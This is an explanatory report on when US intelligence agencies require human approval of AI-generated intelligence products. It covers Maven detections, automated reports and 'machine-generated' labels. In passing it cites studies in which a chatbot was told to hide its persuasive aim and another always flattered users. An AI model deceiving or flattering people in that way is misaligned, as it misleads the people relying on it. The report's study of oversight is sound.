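# Human approval of machine-generated intelligence reports

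## How intelligence reports are made and who approves them

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign armies, governments and other threats, work out what it means, and send the results to people who make decisions. In the United States, they are the President, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*. Traditionally, a person wrote each report and other people read it before it went out. Software now finds objects in satellite images and drafts text, and some agencies share products that no person has made or reviewed. Agencies therefore have to decide when a person must still approve a product before it goes out, and what that approval should involve.

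Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it concerns geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, which analysts draw from imagery and other location data. US law divides GEOINT into imagery, imagery intelligence and geospatial information. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018), an introduction for the agencies and military services that produce GEOINT, gives an example of each. A satellite picture of some buildings is imagery. If an analyst concludes from the picture that the buildings belong to a factory for a particular weapon, that conclusion is imagery intelligence. The roads, elevations and building outlines on a map of the same place are geospatial information.

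The main national producer is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, an on-stage interview, NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, summed up its mission as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He said it had about 16,000 staff, some 1,500 of whom worked inside military commands.

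### One image, from request to reader

Flash floods struck Kenya in spring 2024. In *Remarks as prepared for NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*, Whitworth (2024) told an industry conference how a picture of the flooding reached the Kenyan government. The stages of production are easiest to see by following that picture.

The first stage is direction, in which staff turn someone's need for information into a request. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017), the US military's doctrine on the subject, staff first search what the agencies already hold. If they find a gap, they ask for new collection, and the request competes with everyone else's. For Kenya, NGA's round-the-clock operations center immediately tasked both government and commercial satellites.

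Collection means taking the picture. An optical satellite cannot see through cloud, so it could not photograph the flooded area until the sky cleared. Processing then turns the sensor's data into a file that a person can open and measure. The Joint Chiefs already allowed for automated processing in 2017. Processing is probably the least contentious step to automate, since it adds no claim about what is on the ground.

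Exploitation is the extraction of information from the processed image. An analyst checks the image against a list of questions, which might include how far the water reaches and which bridges are gone after a flood, or how many aircraft of each type are parked at an airfield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this work into three phases by deadline. In the first phase, analysts answer urgent questions within 24 hours, at the fastest by typing a line into a chat window while watching live video. Second-phase reports take one to seven days and can draw on several missions and several kinds of intelligence. Third-phase studies examine a particular installation or activity in depth and have no fixed deadline.

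Analysts decide what the extracted facts mean. For example, exploitation of an image might show that a depot holds twelve more trucks than last week. To judge that a brigade is preparing to move, an analyst needs evidence from outside the image, such as older images or intercepted messages. The analyst then presents the judgment in a report, an annotated image or a map.

Dissemination means sending that product to readers outside the team that made it. Producers can send it directly to people who have registered an interest, or put it in a database for readers to retrieve. NGA's team at US Africa Command sent the Kenya image to the American defense attaché to pass on to Kenya's director of military intelligence. Whitworth himself sent it to the Secretary of Defense and two other senior officials. The Kenyans then prepared a request for further support, and the sequence began again.

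In practice, the work is less orderly than this, and the Joint Chiefs allow stages to run at the same time or be skipped. Official lists of the stages also differ. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists no separate step for analysis between exploitation and dissemination. NATO's intelligence doctrine, *AJP-2*, includes evaluation, analysis and interpretation in "processing," a word that American doctrine uses for preparing the data. A claim that software does "only the processing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

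### Raw and finished intelligence

Intelligence is raw until someone evaluates it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*, an analyst producing finished intelligence evaluates and interprets the raw material, combines it with other information and puts it in context.

Analysts are the main readers of raw intelligence, which they use to write finished reports. Policymakers mostly read these reports and use them to choose between courses of action. Members of Congress do not routinely see raw intelligence or learn the identities of sources. The Congressional Research Service says they also do not routinely receive certain reports tailored to the President. A commander may want both a finished assessment of what the enemy intends and a raw live feed that shows where the enemy is.

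Raw imagery can be shared widely. Early in the war in Ukraine, NGA gave more than 6,000 Ukrainian users access to commercial satellite pictures as soon as they were collected, with "no delay or intermediary," as Whitworth put it. The pictures contained no analysis to approve, and the users knew they were looking at pictures.

The reader of a finished report is in a weaker position. A minister who reads that a certain building is a weapons factory usually has neither the image nor the training to check the claim, and has to rely on the people who approved it. Whitworth said his workforce adds "understanding and context" to an image, and the minister has little chance of noticing if that understanding is wrong.

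### Who reads a report before it leaves

Roughly four people handle a report before it goes out: the analyst who writes it, a colleague, a supervisor, and someone authorized to release it. Their titles and the number of people involved vary between agencies. Each person's ability to catch problems depends mostly on what they know and what material they have in front of them.

The analyst is the only one of the four certain to have looked hard at the image, so the analyst has to catch errors such as a decoy taken for the real thing, a shadow taken for a vehicle, or last month's picture filed under today's date. Agencies hold analysts personally responsible for this work. The CIA once held "stand-down" sessions for its analysts and managers, where one message was that each of them "must accept personal accountability" for the quality of their work.

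Showing a draft to peers, often in other agencies, is what intelligence officers call coordination. A peer who follows the same army through its communications may know that the supposed missile canisters are water pipes, or that the brigade moves out every October for an exercise. Coordination catches missing evidence and rival explanations, but because it takes time, it is easy to cut short. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) examined the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Formal assessments of that kind can take months, but this one's main authors had less than a week to draft it and less than two days to coordinate it formally with other agencies. The CIA's reviewers found that departures from standard practice in drafting, coordination and review had impeded rigorous work, especially on the most contentious judgment.

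A supervisor reviews the report's reasoning and expression. They check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the evidence justifies the word "probably", whether the report contradicts the office's recent reports, and whether it meets the written tradecraft standards for sourcing and uncertainty. They can do most of this from the text alone, without opening the image.

Supervisors can also make a report worse, or leave their analysts believing that they have. In 2015 two complainants alleged that senior intelligence officials at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, were rewriting reports to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful than it was. The DoD Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) drew on interviews with 120 witnesses and did not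 substantiate the charge of falsification. In a later statement, the Inspector General said investigators had also found no systematic or intentional distortion, but reported a "troubling and widespread perception" among analysts who had worked on the products.

The last person decides whether the report may be sent, and to whom. This person considers whether sending it could expose a source, reveal how good a satellite's camera is, or give an ally something the law does not allow that ally to have. Foreign disclosure officers advise on the last of these risks. Officials quite low in the organization can hold this authority. At night, one senior official on the floor of NGA's operations center can act on new GEOINT without prompting from the director. NGA staff inside military commands also do not need the director's permission to help a commander, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations.

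Each of these four people checks something different. If the analyst miscounts the aircraft, a supervisor who has only the text will probably pass the wrong number, and so will the official who releases the report. The later signatures add confidence that the report is well argued and safe to send, but much less confidence that the aircraft count is correct.

Even before AI arrived, not every report went through the whole chain in the same way. Chat messages sent during a live video feed cannot wait for four readers. For longer products, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Combatant Command Intelligence Directorate Internal Communications Processes* (2018) compared five regional headquarters. At the headquarters responsible for defending North America, divisions followed different review procedures for similar products until an October 2018 memorandum set a common procedure. Many military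 analysts had arrived at their commands without formal training in the analytic standards. Any comparison of software with "normal human review" should therefore specify which office's review is the baseline.

### Image detectors and language models

The main argument for using software is the volume of data. In 2024 Whitworth expected the amount of GEOINT data to at least triple within five to ten years, and said that NGA could not solve the problem by hiring. The two kinds of AI involved fail in different ways.

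An image detector is a form of computer vision. People first mark and name objects in a large number of pictures, which is called data labeling, and the training procedure adjusts the software until its marks agree with theirs. For each object it detects in a new image, the detector lists a location, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. For example, it might label an object at particular coordinates "missile launcher" with a score of 0.87. Project Maven, the Pentagon program whose imagery work NGA took over in 2023, produces large volumes of these detections.

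Somebody has to choose the score above which a detection counts. Lowering this threshold gives more false alarms, while raising it gives more misses. An entry marked 0.87 has an 87 percent chance of being right only if testers have checked that about 87 in every 100 such entries are right, on images like the ones now coming in. Snow, fresh camouflage or an unfamiliar sensor can make the scores unreliable without changing how they look. A conventional detector also works from a fixed list of classes, so it may give a new type of vehicle the nearest familiar label, or none.

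All this is harder because the objects are rare. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth compared NGA's task with that of an airport checkpoint camera, where the traveler's face fills about 80 percent of the view. The objects his analysts look for fill about 0.00002 percent, a figure he deliberately made imprecise, and their owners are often trying to hide them. In a hypothetical search, software examines a million patches of ground, of which 100 contain a launcher. If it finds 95 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on one empty patch in a thousand, it will report 95 real launchers and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in eleven will be correct. Even a detector this good can't produce a reliable list of launchers, but its reports are very useful for showing analysts where to look.

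NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has made progress toward accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but gives no figures. Even a detector with the same error rate as an analyst will make far more mistakes in total, because it examines far more imagery.

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The model writes a report by predicting one small piece of text at a time, and the result is fluent whether or not it is true. Specialists call a confident falsehood a hallucination, such as an invented source, a changed number, or two separate events merged into one. Giving the model the right documents reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the model can still misstate what they say. A subtler error is dropping a qualification, so that a source's "possibly" becomes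 a plain statement.

A detection comes with coordinates, so a reviewer who has the image can check that spot and see whether a launcher is there. A false sentence in a well-written paragraph looks like the true ones around it, so the reviewer has to trace each claim back to its source. The two technologies are also converging. In 2024 NGA was already working on models that combine language, imagery and location data, and one such system could find an object, interpret it and write the report.

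A system that generates intelligence reports from images would do the work of the analyst, who was the only person in the old chain certain to have examined the image. The supervisor and the releasing official might still sign each report as before. An agency could also remove these two checks. It might lose very little by doing this for a flood map or a routine ship count, but it could lose a great deal for a report that a building is a military target. Which of these human checks may an agency remove, for which products, and on what conditions?

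## Where sorting imagery ends and a machine-made product begins

### From Project Maven to NGA's present systems

By 2017 American military drones were recording more video than the available analysts could watch, and some footage went unseen. Five people might watch one screen all day and still miss things, according to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview with a reporter who wrote a book on the subject. Satellites posed the same problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, which sells satellite pictures, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

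Project Maven began as a triage tool, launched by the Pentagon in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects. Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and now heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that people got tired and missed things, so the early aim was for software to flag what deserved attention and spare them from watching a screen 16 hours a day (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

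It has since grown into two main products. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models that find objects in imagery and video. Maven Smart System is map-based software, built mainly by Palantir, that displays those detections alongside other information. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected object, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike in the same program. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered NGA to transfer its part in running Maven Smart System to Stanley's office.

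NGA's analysts still use Maven's computer vision. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who succeeded Whitworth as the agency's director in November 2025, told Congress that Maven helps analysts to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence" (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*).

Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and that NGA received "millions" of detections a day. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users for Maven Smart System in 2026, a projection based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

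If "millions" means only two million detections a day, checking them all would require about 133 checks a day from each of the roughly 15,000 people NGA (2026) reported employing, many of whom don't work with imagery. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that AI puts on objects. At this volume, they and military users probably check the labels that somebody intends to use and leave most of the rest unchecked.

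### Five steps from sorting to sending

Software can rank images, mark objects in them, write a finding, assemble a product and send it. At each step, a different person is best placed to stop an error.

Ranking puts the night's images most likely to show something new at the top of the queue. It adds no claim to any report. If the software ranks the airfield too low, an analyst who reads the whole queue will still reach it, but one who has time for only the top tenth will miss it. In that case, the last person who could have prevented the error is whoever decided how much of the queue to read. Agencies rank and sort text in the same way. NGA's Maritime Safety Office uses software to help categorize 1,100 automated messages a day, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to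 help analysts sift vast data troves*).

Next, the software draws boxes around eleven shapes on the airfield and labels each one "fighter." The analyst sees that one box contains a fuel truck and deletes its label. A fighter the software missed is harder to catch, because reviewers tend to overlook what the machine did not flag. The analyst is the last safeguard against both mistakes, provided he or she looks at the whole image and not just the boxes.

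The software can then turn the boxes into a finding, such as "Eleven fighters on the north apron, up from four yesterday." Whitworth told reporters in 2024 that computer vision, which NGA had used for decades, "sometimes renders automatic findings and text," according to a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2024). He said the new part was that trained models could do this while the staff were asleep or looking at something else. Language models extend the range of possible findings. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, has said that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time.

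Once an image has been described in a sentence, people can pass on the sentence without the image. An analyst can still find the fuel truck by comparing the sentence with the picture. But if the analyst reads only the sentence, they know no more about the airfield than a supervisor would, and nobody after them is likely to correct the count.

Software assembles a product by putting the finding into a standard layout with a picture, a map and a classification marking. NGA already makes maps largely this way. Whitworth said in 2025 that its staff had produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, and that automation had cut the time for one map from about two months to 20 minutes. If software assembles the airfield report, the official who authorizes its release is the last person to see it and is unlikely to catch a wrong count.

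Finally, the software sends the report to everyone on a distribution list. No one at the agency has read it, so only the recipients could notice that this particular count is wrong. Somebody wrote the distribution rule in advance, and somebody may have accredited the model. NGA's accreditation process evaluates how a program developed and tested its model, and by May 2025 two models had passed. Such an evaluation can show that a model usually counts aircraft well, but it cannot catch an error in a particular report, such as three aircraft missed because of that morning's snow.

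An agency can automate these steps in any order. If an analyst writes a report and software sends it, the analyst has still checked the content. If software reads the image and a duty officer sends the result, the officer can stop it, though perhaps without having opened the image. NGA tells readers which steps were automated, in a notice that distinguishes machine exploitation from machine dissemination, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. If both are automated, no one inside the agency checks the product before it goes out. In June 2025, Whitworth said that NGA was circulating such products to senior readers.

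### What agencies have said about AI-written reports

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted." But The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* cited Politico for the description "fully autonomous," and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said no humans were involved.

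These descriptions imply different amounts of human checking. The report was AI-assisted if an analyst chose the sources and edited the text, and machine-generated if nobody read it before dissemination. AI may also have written every word before a manager approved the report, in which case "written without humans" would be accurate about the drafting but misleading about the review. The public descriptions do not make clear which of these happened.

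Ellis was clearer about the future, saying that AI "coworkers" in the CIA's analysis software will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor reported that this would happen within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

He also said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts." Whether that proves true will depend on how much it helps with key judgments, the main conclusions that an assessment puts first because busy readers may read nothing else. Whoever drafts them has to choose which conclusion to put first and whether to write "likely" or "very likely." His statement is weak if the analyst starts from a machine's conclusions and looks for reasons to change them, and stronger if the software only condenses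 an assessment the analyst has already written.

Other officials have promised, in fairly general terms, to keep people in charge. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency would take "smart risks" with new technology but that only people could decide which path to follow. He did not mention AI-written reports. Bredenkamp said people at NGA would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most," according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). In the same year, NGA told contractors it planned to buy tools for a move to "autonomous, predictive, data-centric GEOINT."

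A promise that people will make the decisions does not guarantee that anyone will check the reports they rely on. A president who orders a strike after reading an unchecked machine-generated report has still made a human decision. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, came closer to addressing this problem at the event where Ellis spoke. He wanted analysts to be free to experiment with AI without exposing policymakers to "unrefined outputs."

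Whitworth said in June 2025 that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation might be areas where "a human needs to double check." He uses the same three terms to summarize NGA's whole mission. Taken literally, his exception could cover nearly everything the agency does, yet NGA was already sending out products that nobody had checked. He presumably meant only some of the work in each area, and an agency applying the principle would have to specify which work.

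### Three definitions of "finished"

One way to draw the line is to let software sort imagery and require a person to approve any finished product. Where the line falls then depends on what "finished" means, which could refer to a product's content, its form or its effect on readers.

Under a content definition, a product is finished if it makes a judgment. This fits the usual idea of what intelligence services are for. In *ai and expertise*, a CIA analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate to officers, who first sense the world and then make sense of it. Software that only sorts pictures would count as sensing.

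Under a form definition, a product is finished if it looks like a report. To apply this rule, officials would only have to check whether an item used the agency's template. Under an effect definition, a product is finished if readers act on it without further analysis, whatever it looks like.

The definitions give different results in four hard cases.

| Case | Content: does it make a judgment? | Form: does it look like a report? | Effect: do readers act without further analysis? |
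|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic aircraft count sent to a commander | Only if identifying an aircraft counts as a judgment | Depends on the layout | Yes, if the commander relies on it directly |
| Alert that a unit acts on at once | Only if identifying the object counts as a judgment | No | Yes |
| AI draft that an analyst edits lightly | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Human report that uses only images the machine selected | Yes | Yes | Usually |

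CSIS reports that software can now do most of the work of counting vehicles or people in an image, so the aircraft count is a realistic case. Even a count of "eleven fighters" requires someone or something to conclude that each shape is an aircraft rather than a decoy, and a fighter rather than a trainer. NGA uses terms such as "confirm" and "probable" to show how sure it is of such conclusions. If identification counts as a judgment, so does every label from an image detector, and the content definition covers millions of items a day. Excluding identification would leave out errors that could lead to an airstrike on a decoy.

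The definition based on form is worse. It would treat a count as finished when it appears in a sentence under a letterhead but not when it appears as a number on a map, although the commander would learn the same thing from both. Producers could also easily avoid the rule by dropping the template.

Commercial and official usage is no more reliable. NGA's Luno program buys what ExecutiveGov calls finished intelligence products, such as change detection, instead of raw imagery. A change-detection product may do little more than mark where a new picture differs from an old one, leaving an analyst to explain the difference. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs US spy satellites and generally leaves interpretation to other agencies, but in remarks prepared for a 2026 conference, it credited AI with helping it deliver "intelligence products" at unprecedented speed. Whitworth told the Council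 on Foreign Relations that the gap between a pixel and an analysis "is getting really narrow."

The alert is the best case for the effect definition. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff using Maven began telling the Ukrainians what they had found. According to Bateman and Manson, the staff called these items "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. But the Ukrainians used them as target locations, sometimes attacking within seconds of an American find.

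Machine detections can also go straight to the people who use them. In exercises, an NGA system called GAMBLER has sent AI detections to handheld devices for everyone from a brigade commander down to members of a platoon. A platoon has no imagery analysts, and a larger headquarters may not have time to use the ones it has. Whitworth said that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

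The effect definition also has faults. Under it, a raw video feed becomes a finished product when a commander acts on it, and so does one of the unanalyzed satellite pictures that NGA shared if a Ukrainian officer spots a tank in it. The agency also can't be sure what readers will do with what it sends. It would help to limit the definition to items to which a person or a machine has added a claim, which excludes bare pictures and video. It would also help to base the definition on the use that the agency should expect, so that a detection is unfinished when sent to an analyst's queue but finished when sent to a platoon.

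With those limits, the effect definition handles the aircraft count and the alert better than the other two definitions do, but it does not establish that a person must approve every finished item. An alert about an incoming missile may be worthless after a minute's review, and no agency could staff a review of millions of detections. An agency that used this definition would know which unchecked claims its readers rely on, and would have to decide which of them justify the delay of a review.

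Defining "finished" doesn't help much with the AI draft, because people can agree that the report is finished and still disagree about who made it. The report counts as AI-assisted because the analyst's name is on it, whether the analyst traced every claim to its source or only corrected punctuation. A record of which claims the analyst checked would be more informative than the name or the number of edits.

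### How triage shapes a human report

A person can write a report using only machine-selected images, with a careful supervisor and a proper sign-off. Everyone involved may do their job well and still be wrong about what is on the ground because of images they never saw.

A made-up search for missile launchers shows how large this effect can be. Software cuts a region's satellite imagery into 1,000,000 tiles, of which 500 contain a launcher. Its recall is 90 percent, so it flags 90 percent of the tiles with launchers. Its false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, so it also flags one in 200 empty tiles.

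- Real launchers flagged: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- Empty tiles flagged: 999,500 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Total alerts: about 5,450
- Launchers missed: 500 − 450 = 50

Only about one alert in twelve is real, but checking the alerts takes far less time than checking every tile. At 30 seconds a tile, an analyst would need about 45 hours for the alerts and more than 8,300 hours for all the tiles. Agencies have good reason to keep the software, because most tiles would probably go unread without it.

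The analysts can throw out the 5,000 false alarms, but they never see the tiles containing the 50 missed launchers. Even if they judge every alert perfectly, they will find only 450 of the 500 launchers, or 90 percent. If they recognize 95 percent of the launchers they are shown, they will find about 428, or 86 percent. The share of launchers that ends up in the report is the software's recall multiplied by the analysts' success rate.

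The software's threshold therefore affects the report's conclusions. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 98 percent and the false-positive rate to 3 percent. The software would then miss only 10 launchers, but it would produce about 30,500 alerts, which would take 254 hours to read instead of 45. Keeping the higher threshold would save about 209 hours of work but miss 40 more launchers. That may be a sensible trade for a routine survey but a terrible one for warning of an attack, which Whitworth described to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, as part of a "no-fail mission." An engineer may have chosen the threshold months earlier for a different purpose, and the person who signs the report may not know about that choice.

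Reports that something is absent depend on triage more than other reports do. The lack of an alert is good evidence that a single tile contains no launcher, because it lowers the chance of one from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But across the whole region, 50 launchers remain in tiles without alerts. If the software flagged nothing in the northern valley, an analyst who writes "we observed no launchers in the northern valley" may not have looked at any pictures of it.

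The missed launchers may also have something in common. Suppose 40 of the 500 launchers stand under a new type of camouflage netting and the software finds none of them. If it finds 450 of the other 460, its overall recall is still 90 percent. But the report would omit an entire group of launchers, quite possibly the ones the enemy most wanted to hide.

Checking a random sample of the rejected tiles works poorly when targets are this rare. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.5 launchers on average, and there is a 60 percent chance that it would contain none. Running the software on pictures of launchers whose positions are already known is more efficient. With 200 known launchers, a recall of 90 percent would produce about 20 misses to examine. This test is reliable only to the extent that the known launchers resemble the hidden ones, so somebody has to keep adding pictures that cover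 new camouflage, sensors and seasons.

An analyst with a reason to look can still go back to the missed tiles. That may not be possible if software also helps choose what satellites photograph. NGA lists using AI in collection planning among its aims. If such a system sends the satellite elsewhere on the morning the launchers move, there will be no picture to check.

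## Labels that tell readers no human checked a product

NGA has dropped the human check for some of its products and tells readers so. In June 2025 Whitworth said the agency had adopted a template that goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT." He called these products "100 percent machine-generated" and suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely, according to Breaking Defense. He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so they could assess it and perhaps "ask additional questions."

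Software also fills in the label's matrix, the part that separates machine exploitation from machine dissemination. According to an NGA spokesperson, the software uses information included with the product. If that information wrongly recorded that an analyst had exploited the image, the label would contain the same error, and readers would have no reason to question it.

NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full wording. It has not said publicly how many products go out this way, on which subjects, how often they are wrong, or who decides that a type of product can skip review. The missing error rate is the most serious gap, because a reader who knows only that a machine made a product can't tell how much to doubt it.

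Nothing NGA has said publicly since then suggests that it has stopped using the label. Bredenkamp and NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, described the agency's use of AI to Congress in spring 2026, and neither mentioned the label. According to Breaking Defense, Bredenkamp promised in May 2026 that a new AI framework, which would also cover governance, would come "very soon." Meanwhile, automation has spread. Markham testified that automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work and that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users, up from 20,000 in 2025.

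### What has to be true for a label to work

When a product needs sign-off, someone at the agency is responsible for finding the errors. A label hands that job to the reader. For it to protect readers as well as a competent review would, four things have to be true:

- The reader sees the label.
- The reader understands what it means for this product.
- The reader can discount the product or question it.
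- The label stays with the finding when someone copies it into another report.

The label works only if all four conditions hold. If each held 90 percent of the time when the ones before it did, the label would work only about 66 percent of the time.

People notice a prominent label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent of them remembered the label afterward. The share who actually noticed it is probably a little lower, since 29.5 percent of people who saw no label also said they remembered one.

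Understanding the label is harder, because "machine-generated GEOINT" could describe both a flood map from a model that is right 99 times in 100 and an aircraft count from one that is right 80 times in 100. Readers also differ in what they know about AI. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They worked with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, then gave 16 senior officials fictional AI findings in an exercise about election security.

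The officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One official said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to make a decision. That official would have learned from a label that there was something to worry about, but not how much to worry.

### Whether readers discount what a machine wrote

The British chatbot experiment also tested whether the label affected how much the bot persuaded people. On a 100-point scale, the bot moved people 12.6 points toward its position when they saw no label and 13.1 points when they saw one, which is practically the same. A third group saw the label plus the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue and an order to hide its aim. Their views moved only 6.3 points.

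The plain label may have failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of each group knew they were talking to an AI. A minister reading a satellite report might not know that a machine wrote it, so the label could have more effect in that case.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Only 31 percent of those told nothing guessed that AI was the author, so the AI label gave most readers new information. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet it had no significant effect on how much the argument persuaded them or how accurate they judged it to be. The word "expert"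 may have made the AI seem more credible. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) does report lower accuracy ratings for labeled content, but limited effects beyond that.

More detailed warnings have a mixed record. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they remained about as sure they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers worry that such warnings give "a false sense of protection."

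The warning in that study described a general tendency, while the disclosure that halved persuasion in the British experiment described what that particular bot was about to do. If this specificity matters, a label such as "this model often misses aircraft on snow, and it snowed last night" would help NGA's readers more than "machine-generated." Nobody appears to have tested this on intelligence reports.

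Even a reader who takes a warning seriously may not discount the right things. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In one, people watched a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 with no warning, 0.62 when a warning beforehand said the video was fake, and −0.29 when noise covered the confession. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect, although a video known to be fake deserves no weight. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a made-up story.

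The same warning on a genuine video lowered the average from 2.18 to 1.29. A label on intelligence reports can do similar damage because it looks the same on correct and incorrect ones. Suppose 10 of 100 machine-generated aircraft counts are wrong. A reader who trusts every count accepts 10 errors, and a reader who doubts every count also doubts the 90 correct ones. The label doesn't help either reader find the errors, but an analyst who opens the images might find them.

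### What an official can do with a doubt

The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading political arguments, seeking advice or watching videos. Officials have more reason to be careful. The 16 in the CETaS exercise scrutinized the AI findings much more than they would normally scrutinize other intelligence, and asked for evidence from sources they could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause, and were willing to let it trigger an investigation but not, by itself, a high-stakes action. But they knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

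This is the best evidence that senior readers would use a label as Whitworth hoped. But they also considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and some wanted a briefing beforehand. An official reading a machine-generated report at three in the morning may have neither. If a commander asks whether the eleven fighters are fighters, someone has to open the image to answer. The agency then does the review anyway, but after dissemination and only for products that made someone suspicious, which a wrong but plausible count probably won't do.

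Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that final products would usually need to say only that AI had been used. They reasoned that the analyst remained responsible for weighing the software's error rate and limits before reaching a judgment. This reasoning makes sense for an AI-assisted product, but it doesn't support a short label on a product that no analyst has seen.

### What happens when someone copies the finding

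When a staff officer types "eleven fighters, up from four yesterday" into a longer assessment, the label in the original template is not carried over. If two other offices do the same, a fourth may believe that three sources agree, when all three got the number from one unchecked image.

Software could prevent some of this. An NGA program manager described a recently deployed system in which an analyst writes a report once and the software fills in every other format and distribution channel, according to *Mission Focus*, the US Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's account of an event it held in July 2026. A system like that could put the label in every version, if its designers gave every format a place for it. It couldn't keep the label attached to a sentence that someone retypes or repeats in a briefing.

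Intelligence services also leave out technical detail deliberately. Hughes and colleagues describe an analyst reducing a model's many error measures to two ratings, for accuracy and consistency, and then combining those into a single confidence rating. That rating would influence the choice between "likely" and "highly likely" in the final report. This is reasonable, since few ministers want a table of error rates, and Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping the details available on request. But the reader may see only an ordinary probability word, with no sign of where it came from.

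Caveats got lost before AI, too. The Butler Review, Britain's 2004 inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that several key judgments had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. In 2026, readers of a false cargo report did not know at first that it had come from AI. A label is probably less likely to survive in later reports than to meet any of the other three conditions.

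### When speed justifies a label

The best argument for a label is that it adds no delay. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI outputs by hand could use up whatever time the software had saved. An alert about a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes is worthless after a fifteen-minute review. With a label, the recipient at least knows that no human checked the alert. A 2024 federal framework accepted AI-only reports if they carried a sufficient warning.

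The argument applies to products that would lose most of their value during a review, and to detections too numerous for any staff to review. It is strongest where the reader can also check the claim easily. For example, a rescue team using an unchecked flood map will soon see whether a road is under water.

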